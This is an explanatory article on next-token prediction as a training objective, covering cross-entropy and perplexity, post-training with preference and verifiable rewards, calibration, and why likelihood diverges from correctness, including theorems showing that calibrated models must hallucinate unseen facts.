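# Next-token prediction as a training objective: likelihood, correctness, and rewards for verifying or abstaining

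## What next-token prediction optimises

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Developers first train almost all such models with next-token prediction. They run existing text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951.

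The method needs no human labels because the word after each position is already in the text, so developers can train on almost anything they can collect. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text. But predicting what came next in a text is a different target from saying what is true, and how far the two coincide depends on exactly what the training rewards.

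### Tokens and the probability of a text

Models work on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and spaces. Developers usually build the vocabulary, the list of tokens, by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through a toy case. In the string "abcababc" the most frequent pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. On a large collection of real text, the same procedure gives most common words their own token. Vocabularies have become large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University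 of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, lists 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest model.

A model that only ever predicts one token still defines a probability for a whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". If each word in the text "Snow is white" is one token, a model might give "Snow" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, "is" 0.2 after "Snow", and "white" 0.5 after "Snow is". The whole text then has probability 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, which is the model's likelihood for that text.

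The chain rule holds for any distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude from this that any such distribution, even one containing only correct proofs, can be represented by some next-token predictor. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not by itself prevent a model from giving correct answers, but this result does not establish what a model will learn from the objective.

### The loss, and where it is smallest

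In training, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, and average over the N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy loss. For "Snow is white" the three terms are 4.605, 1.609 and 0.693, which add up to 6.908 and average 2.303. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here exactly 10, so over this text the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens at each step. Perplexities of models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable, because the average runs over tokens. The logarithm heavily penalises giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds more than six times as much to the total as a token that it gave 0.5.

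If the training text had been "Snow is black", and the model had given "black" a probability of 0.5 after "Snow is", the loss would again be 2.303.

For any context, the expected loss is the sum of two terms. One is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given what came before. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies in the text and is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce only the divergence. The entropy is a property of the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, and no model's expected loss can be lower than it, though the entropy falls when the model can use more of the preceding text. For the whole sequence, Baptista and colleagues state that the loss is smallest when the model reproduces the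 text's own conditional distribution at every position, provided the family of models is rich enough to contain that distribution.

Next-token prediction can favour a wrong answer over the right one if the wrong answer is more common in the training text. Suppose that in a corpus, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Sydney" 70% of the time and by "Canberra" 30% of the time. A model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.611 on that token, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has the right answer, but its expected loss is 3.227, more than five times as high.

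The formula contains the model's probabilities and, because it averages over the corpus, the frequencies of tokens there, but it has no term for truth. Sebastian Raschka notes on his website that the objective provides no direct labels for factual correctness, which has to come from the data, the model's capacity and later training.

In practice, the objective pushes a model towards true continuations where those are the common ones. In real corpora, for example, Canberra usually appears as Australia's capital, so a model learns to favour that answer. An encyclopaedia article and a comedy sketch also make different continuations likely, and a model that reproduces conditional frequencies will reproduce this difference. The objective therefore favours truth only as far as the corpus reflects it. In some cases, though, the likelier text is the wrong answer for reasons that have little to do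 with false statements in the data.

### Training on true prefixes, generating from the model's own

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions. When it predicts the third token of "Snow is white", its input is "Snow is", even if it gave "falls" the highest probability after "Snow". This is called teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. It makes training fast because the whole text is known in advance, so the network can compute its predictions for all positions in one pass, with a mask that blocks each position from using the tokens after it.

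When generating text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks a token (either the most likely one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities), and the program appends it to the text and repeats. Unlike in training, the input includes the model's own earlier output, including any errors. If the rule picks "falls" after "Snow", every later prediction is conditioned on "Snow falls".

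Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher-forced training and autoregressive generation should be kept separate, because critics of "next-token prediction" often confuse them. A model could have accurate next-token probabilities on true prefixes and still go wrong when it continues from its own output. It could also fail to learn accurate probabilities in the first place. Teacher forcing scores tokens one by one on existing text, so it never checks whether a complete answer generated by the model is correct.

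### The later stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Everything developers do afterwards is called post-training. Many developers now add a mid-training stage between the two, which uses the same loss on more carefully chosen text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* used 15.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 1.9 trillion for mid-training.

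Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the model learns to imitate these examples just as a base model learns to imitate web text. The loss is often computed only on the response tokens, so that the model does not train on the user's question. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. For the same *K2-Horizon* model, it used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the pretraining amount.

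Learning from human preferences changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict their verdicts, and the language model then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Baptista and colleagues write the objective, up to a change of sign, as

maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where y is a response that the model itself has generated, r is the reward, and the second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference version it started from. The constant β sets how strong this pull is. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a cheaper relative, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. In RLHF the score belongs to a complete response of the model's own making, which is new. But it measures what judges prefer, and judges can prefer a confident, well-written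 error.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes correctness part of the objective. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for this method, in which the model receives a reward only if its response passes an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. The verifier, which performs the check, may be a program, a proof checker or another model, and any errors it makes carry over into the reward.

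*Tülu 3* reports scores after each stage for a model with 405 billion parameters, and they show the objectives pulling in different directions:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (share of chat responses that a judge model prefers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
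| PopQA (factual recall) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Preference training raised the chat score by almost 20 points but lowered the score on competition mathematics (MATH), and RLVR more than made up the loss. The drop on MATH may not be typical, since this is one model and its arithmetic scores did not fall in the same way. Factual recall, in the last row, hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, which fits the usual view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining.

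The order of the training stages varies. Lambert and colleagues went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO to RLVR, extending the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. The *K2-Horizon* team trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, each in a separate domain, then merged them and did supervised fine-tuning last. One of the five domains combined instruction following with abstention.

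### Calibration, hallucination and abstention

Whether a model could decline to answer at the right moments depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its stated or implied probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain calibration with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Dawid. A weak requirement is that the forecaster's average probability of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement is that the probabilities match at every level, so that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast.

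Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. If it rains on a third of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 33 per cent chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Minimising cross-entropy tends to produce calibration as a by-product. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70 per cent on its favourite answer but is right only 60 per cent of the time. If there are just two possible answers, its expected loss is 0.696, and lowering the 70 to 60 reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided that the model can compute in advance how likely it is to give each answer. The full argument is partly conjecture, since the paper proves one step and supports the others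 with weaker results and experiments.

Experiments support this fairly well. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models that had been through instruction training by reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated in any format. So the training stages that make a model useful can damage the link between its probabilities and how often it is right.

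A perfectly calibrated model can still make false statements. If a base model assigns 60 per cent probability to the right answer and the rest to wrong ones, and its output is drawn at random from that distribution, it will give a wrong answer four times in ten. A plausible but false statement by a model is called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". They also prove a lower bound on errors of this kind, which applies even when the training text contains no errors.

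The model could instead have abstained, which means declining to answer with a response such as "I don't know". Pretraining treats those words like any others. A base model gives them roughly the probability with which they follow similar questions in the corpus. People who write "I don't know" are reporting their own ignorance, so their text tells the model little about the gaps in its own training. The model's probabilities may well reflect its uncertainty, but cross-entropy has no term that would make it abstain when uncertain. Basic RLVR has no such term either, because an abstention fails the check just as a wrong answer does.

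Developers have built everything else on the likelihood of existing text, so how good a proxy for correctness is it? Where the proxy fails, what should they add to training so that checking an answer, or declining to give one, scores better than a wrong guess?

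## How likelihood and correctness come apart

A text can be likely and still wrong for several unrelated reasons. People may repeat the error often. The loss may average over many tokens that are irrelevant to the answer. Many wordings of a true claim may share its probability, or the right answer may be an unusual string of words. Fitting the corpus more closely reduces some of these errors but makes models repeat popular falsehoods more often.

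### Errors that people often repeat

Suppose 60% of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, and the other 40% give the right one. As in the Sydney example, the model with the lowest loss assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, so a program that picks the most likely answer will produce the wrong one every time.

Lowering a model's loss can make its most likely answer wrong. A small model that has learned the corpus badly might assign the wrong answer a probability of only 0.45. Its most likely answer is then right, and its expected loss is 0.718. A larger model that matches the corpus exactly would assign the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, so its most likely answer is wrong even though its expected loss is lower, at 0.673.

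Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested real models for this effect. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, and called a false answer with high likelihood on the training text an "imitative falsehood". One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the answer from the largest was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

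| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Truthful answers (%) | Informative answers (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

Part of the large fall in the "truthful" column comes from the definition. Any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, including "no comment" and the remark about glass, so the small models scored well partly by being uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed across model sizes above the smallest.

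Two further tests strengthen the explanation that the models were repeating popular errors. In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to prewritten true and false answers, so rambling could not improve a model's score. Larger models still did worse, and none did significantly better than random guessing. The team also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, so they did worse only on questions that invited a misconception.

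The team had tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it reliably got right, which biases the test against that model. But on the 380 questions not filtered this way, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest.

With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers 58% of the time, the best result of any model in the main test, compared with 94% for a human participant. Much of that gain came from non-committal replies, since only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. By early 2022, several newer models had done better. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, scored highest but was still well below the human. Larger versions of an Anthropic model did better on the multiple-choice test, but only after developers had trained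 them to behave as if they had read a prompt asking for honesty. Without that training, the larger versions were again less truthful than the smaller ones. These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how often current chatbots repeat superstitions. The results do support the arithmetic above, because fitting the corpus better did not remove popular errors, while training with a different aim helped.

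### One decisive token among many

Suppose a correct solution to a mathematics problem is 200 tokens long, and one of them, a minus sign, determines whether the answer is right. Changing the other 199 would only reword the solution. Model A gives every token a probability of 0.90. Model B gives the minus sign only 0.01 and each of the other tokens 0.95. The losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

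| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 199 routine tokens | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Loss on the minus sign | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Total loss | 21.1 | 14.8 |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Chance of getting the minus sign right | 90% | 1% |

Model B has the lower loss and nearly always fails. It saves so much on the routine tokens that it would keep the lower loss until the probability of the minus sign fell to about one in 52,000. (One sample in a hundred does get the sign right, which matters for later training, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces.)

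In real models too, much of the difference in perplexity between two sentences can come from tokens other than those that make one of them wrong. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They measured how much of the difference in perplexity within each pair came from the words that make one version wrong. On two tests of grammar, those words accounted for at most half of it. Some spillover is expected, because a changed word also changes the context for everything after it. But they also found that accuracy did not rise and fall with the share that came from those words, so a model can pick the right sentence largely because of other tokens.

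### A theorem about long inputs

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a copying task, in which the model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol and must then output the same bits. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, if they encode token positions in one of the ways that most such models use.

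Suppose such a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite bit string α, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Let β be the first N bits of α with one bit flipped. The proof has three steps.

1. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that these models are continuous in a particular sense. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's probabilities for the next symbol are almost the same. When N is large, one flipped bit is a small enough share.
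2. A model that reads β therefore outputs the first N bits of α, so its copy has one wrong bit.
3. That bit adds a limited amount to the total loss, because the software stops probabilities from reaching zero. Perplexity depends on the average loss per bit, so the amount is divided by N and becomes negligible as N grows.

It follows that for any ε > 0, and any N that is large enough,

log-perplexity on β < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

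although the model copies β wrongly. If the model copies α with complete certainty, so that γ is 0, the log-perplexity on the strings it gets wrong tends to zero. To put numbers on it, take 10,000 bits, with 0.999 on each bit of α. The log-perplexity on α is 0.0010. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the log-perplexity on β is 0.0017, and both perplexities round to 1.00.

The averaging also affects learning. Veličković and colleagues show that as the loss on α goes to zero, so does the gradient from β, which would be used in training to correct the mistake.

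They tested the theorem on a small Transformer they had trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. α was a row of zeros, and β was a row of zeros ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying β correctly fell sharply, while β's perplexity approached α's. The Gemma results followed the same trend but were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

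The theorem is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It proves that undetected failures exist, but not that people will often encounter them, and it assumes that the program always picks the most likely bit. Under random sampling, the conclusion holds only if N is large enough for the continuity result to apply and Nγ is still much smaller than one. If Nγ is larger, the model cannot reliably copy even α.

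### Probability belongs to wordings

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, but correctness depends on the claim a string makes, and many strings can make the same claim. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 0.2 each to "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and 0.4 to "Sydney". The correct claim has a total probability of 0.6, but the most likely single string is the wrong answer. Grouping sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did in their calibration tests, combines the probabilities of the different wordings. A method that compares the likelihoods of individual strings doesn't correct for this split, whether it is scoring a multiple-choice test or using an answer's likelihood as a sign of confidence.

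Length causes a similar distortion. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a long text has a low probability even if every token is a good choice. A 70-token translation with a probability of 0.9 at each token has a probability of about 0.0006 as a whole. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, an empty translation is more likely than the 70-token one.

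A translation model can assign its highest probability to a wrong translation. Translation programs usually look for a likely output with beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations in parallel and drops the rest, so it can miss the likeliest one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less likely than the best complete one found so far. When they ran it on 2,169 English sentences to translate into German, the model's likeliest translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

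BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures their overlap with a human version. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, while exact search, which always finds the model's likeliest output, scored 2.1. Beam search did better because it failed to find the likeliest output for 57.7% of the sentences.

A rule against very short outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, many of the likeliest translations were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought the lengths about right, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0, on the roughly half of the sentences that were quick enough to search). Exact search beat beam search, with a score of 37.9, only when they gave the program the length of the human translation. Likelihood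 was therefore a decent guide for choosing among translations of the right length, but a very poor one for comparing translations of different lengths. *Digging Errors in NMT*, a 2021 follow-up, reports a sentence for which an empty output ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth.

The empty translations, unlike popular falsehoods, are mostly a failure to fit the data. A model that reproduced the frequencies in a corpus of real translations would almost never produce an empty translation. In the strongest system Stahlberg and Byrne tested, the most likely output was empty for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of their main model. Even a perfect model would still divide probability among wordings, because people phrase the same thing in different ways.

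### Right answers that are unusual text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which has exactly one right answer. The sender has moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves each one back. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

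The prediction rests on Bayesian reasoning. A model that cannot decode perfectly has to combine uncertain evidence from the cipher with what it has learned about which words usually follow which. Suppose the evidence favours the right word over a similar one by ten to one, but the similar word is fifty times as common in that position. The wrong word is then five times as probable as the right one. A program that decodes letter by letter avoids this error because its evidence is never uncertain.

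The effect persisted in a model trained for reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did almost as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had done on probable ones, but the gap between the two was no narrower than GPT-4's. The same pattern appeared when the model decoded Pig Latin, reversed a list of words or swapped certain words with their neighbours. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

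How common the task was mattered less. Shifting letters by 13 places is a common cipher on the internet, while shifting them by 12 is rare. Earlier models were much worse at the rare cipher, but o1-preview did about equally well on both when the message was a probable sentence. On less probable messages, it again did worse on the rare one. It also did better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse order once every word began with "i", which makes sorting harder.

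McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect persisted. The model still generates its reasoning token by token, with a bias towards probable text, and it may also favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. They suggest using ordinary program code for such steps. Since o1-preview dates from September 2024, the gap may well be narrower in its successors, particularly those that can run code. The experiment does show that adding a reward for correct reasoning can raise accuracy a great deal without removing the influence of text frequency.

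### Choosing a model by its perplexity

Developers often compare models by perplexity because it is cheap to compute and needs no marked answers. Apart from the averaging problem, perplexity mixes two things together, how often a model is right and how confident it is. Veličković and colleagues isolate the second with a simple case. A model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity is then

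−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Three made-up models show what can happen:

| Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 |

Choosing by perplexity picks the least accurate of the three models. One of the 90% accurate models has higher perplexity because it is underconfident, and the other because it assigns very high probability to its few wrong answers. Perplexity is a reasonable criterion if you want calibrated probabilities, since the model it picks is the only one whose confidence matches its accuracy, but not if you want the most right answers.

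A model with lower perplexity can also be less accurate about facts in longer text. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied differentially private training, which adds noise to each update so that no single training example has much influence on the model. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles with and without this protection, and had each version write articles on 231 science topics. They then used FactScore, an automatic measure, to split the articles into single claims and calculate the share that the real Wikipedia article supported. The privately trained models often had lower perplexity, but fewer of their claims were supported: 53.6% under the looser of two privacy settings, compared with 56.1% without privacy.

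The perplexity in this comparison is that of text the models had generated, so it reflects fluency and confidence more than fit to real articles. The difference in accuracy is small and FactScore is imperfect, though people who checked a sample of articles about AI also found more errors from the private model. Ramesh and colleagues also found that under the stricter privacy setting, the training loss fell steadily during fine-tuning, but the model ended up no more accurate on the articles about AI than before (31.6% of claims supported, against 32.9% for the original model). The slight drop may be due to chance.

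### Lower loss and higher ability

As language models grew, their loss on held-out text fell and their scores on most tasks rose. Lin and colleagues assumed this trend and presented their questions as an exception to it. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643, which they gave as an example of an error that a closer fit to the data should remove. Such errors come from learning the corpus badly, and as long as a model still makes many of them, reducing the loss will usually make it more accurate.

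A low enough total loss on a correct solution does guarantee a right answer if the program always picks the most likely token. When the total is below ln 2, or 0.693 nats, every token in the solution has a probability above one half, so the program reproduces the whole solution. A low average loss doesn't guarantee this. The strings in the copying theorem have an average loss that tends to zero, but their total loss stays above ln 2. Real solutions rarely have a total loss close to ln 2, since there are so many acceptable ways to word 200 tokens. Model B's total loss in the earlier example was more than twenty times that threshold.

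How closely loss predicts accuracy depends heavily on whether the test resembles the training data. Veličković and colleagues studied this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, and measured each copy's perplexity and accuracy. On new strings of the familiar lengths, the correlation was −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

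The reversal may be unusually sharp because the experiment used a single small model and parity, an artificial task on which Transformers are known to perform poorly when strings are longer. The experiment also found a strong correlation on familiar strings, which fits the broad trend in larger models. Developers are most tempted to use perplexity when nobody can mark the answers, but this often happens with unfamiliar inputs, where perplexity is least reliable. Veličković and colleagues do not propose a replacement for such cases.

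## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Removing every false statement from the training text would keep a model from copying superstitions, but the model would still make false statements. No corpus contains every fact, and a model that fits its corpus closely also gives some probability to claims about the missing facts.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The preprint, which Kalai and colleagues revised for publication in *Nature* in April 2026, explains the reasoning behind their lower bound on such errors.

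### A theorem about one-off facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the result for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model can make up any number of plausible sentences like this, and nearly all would be false. Arithmetic is different, because a model that has learned the rule can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison.

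The theorem assumes favourable conditions for the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the documents are independent samples from one source, and the world does not change. Two further assumptions make errors hard to avoid. False statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%,

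hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. One of the small terms depends on the ratio of true to false statements, and the other is 7/√n for n documents, or 0.0007 for 100 million documents.

Calibration here applies to facts, not tokens. If a model is calibrated, the pieces of information it generates with a probability of about one in a million also have an average probability of about one in a million in real text. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition because a model can be calibrated on tokens and still produce mostly gibberish, as did old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two.

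If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it writes about. The theorem covered only text generated without a prompt, and it did not allow for a model that says "I don't know". The 2025 preprint covered both cases, using a new proof that compares writing a text with judging one.

### Turning a model into a judge

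In what Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem, the task is to label statements as valid or invalid. Half are true statements from the source of the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. This is an ordinary classification task, and learning theorists know a good deal about when such tasks are hard.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. Let K be the number of plausible errors. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/K, count it as "valid", and otherwise count it as an "error". The misclassification rate is the share of statements that this rule gets wrong. The theorem relates it to the rate at which the model generates errors:

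error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/K − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/K is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability those statements have in the source.

The proof deals separately with statements above and below the threshold.

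1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are false statements that it accepts. Each one adds 1/(2K) to the misclassification rate, because errors make up half the test and all K of them are equally likely. But the model generates each of these statements with a probability above 1/K. Its rate of generating them is therefore at least twice what they add to the misclassification rate.
2. Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements that the classifier rejects. Since true statements are the other half of the test, twice this part of the misclassification rate equals the total probability that the source gives to statements below the threshold. The model's own total there differs from that by δ. At most V valid statements can share the model's total, each with a probability of 1/K or less, so they account for no more than V/K. The rest goes to errors.

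Adding the two parts gives the theorem. With prompts, the same proof works if V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and K is the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

The proof applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time, so generating text differently would not avoid the result.

### What a calibrated model has to do with unknown birthdays

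Suppose the source always gives people's correct birthdays, and 20% of its questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Three models have memorised the other 80% perfectly and differ only in how they respond to questions about the missing people.

| Response about a missing person | δ | Minimum error rate from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on all 365 dates | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
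| One arbitrary date, with certainty | 0.20 | none | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | none | 0% |

The first model has the lowest loss, and it almost always gives a wrong date for a missing person. The third never makes an error, but it outputs "I don't know" where the source would have given a date, so its δ is large. The second has an equally large δ with no benefit. A model must be miscalibrated in this way to avoid errors on missing facts, but miscalibration alone does not prevent them.

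The third model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it abstains more often than the source does. Its estimates of how likely it is to be right about each birthday may still be exactly correct.

This also explains why adding abstentions to the corpus doesn't solve the problem. If half the texts about such people say "I don't know" and the other half give the date, a model that matches those frequencies will abstain half the time and guess a date the other half.

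### Why cross-entropy keeps δ small

Training could avoid these errors if it tended to produce a large δ, but minimising the loss pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues show this by imagining a simple adjustment to a trained model. Multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number s, leave the others alone, and rescale everything so that the total is one again. Write P for the share of the source's probability above the threshold and Q for the model's share. The loss then changes by

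−P ln s + ln(sQ + 1 − Q)

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is Q − P, which has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, neither is the slope, so changing s slightly in one direction would reduce the loss.

For example, if the source has 70% of its probability above the threshold and the model only 50%, multiplying the model's probabilities above the threshold by 7/3 and renormalizing corrects its share and lowers the loss by 0.082 nats. A large network can probably learn something close to this adjustment, so training should rarely miss much of this improvement. The argument is similar to the one Nakkiran and colleagues gave for confidence in answers, but requires fewer assumptions because it involves a single threshold. A small δ doesn't show that the model has knowledge, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

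The evidence from real models is indirect. OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that it was much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that these charts measure calibration over four fixed options, which is not the kind of calibration their theorem uses. Measuring that kind directly would require adding up the probabilities of every wording of each fact, which may not be feasible outside artificial settings.

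### Estimating how much the corpus leaves out

The 20% in the birthday example was an assumption. In practice nobody knows how many facts a corpus lacks, but researchers can estimate the number from the corpus itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a corpus has ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two local councillors'. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, meaning the person appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that the next mention has a 20% chance of being about someone new. This works because a mention picked at random is about someone who appears nowhere else in the corpus only if it is a one-off. The share of one-offs is therefore the chance of picking such a mention. In a large corpus, that is nearly the same as the chance that the next mention will be about someone who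 hasn't appeared before.

The proof must still show that a model cannot do well on the missing birthdays. The supplement to the *Nature* paper does this by drawing those birthdays at random after training has finished, which Kalai and colleagues call the key trick. The proof can do this because a model's output cannot depend on an arbitrary fact that was not in its training data. Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction q of the possible dates for some missing person. It will reject the true date with probability 1 − q and accept a random false one with probability q. Half of the test statements are true and half are false, so it will be wrong half the time, whatever q is. The theorem doubles that to an error rate near 100% on these questions, so the overall error rate is at least about as high as their share of all questions.

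Kalai and colleagues' full result, where s is the share of training examples that are one-offs and N is the number of examples, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. If 20% of a billion birthday examples are one-offs and δ is zero, the error rate on birthdays is at least 18.9%. With a million examples the guarantee drops to 7.7%, because the Good-Turing estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than about s, so no proof could raise the minimum much further.

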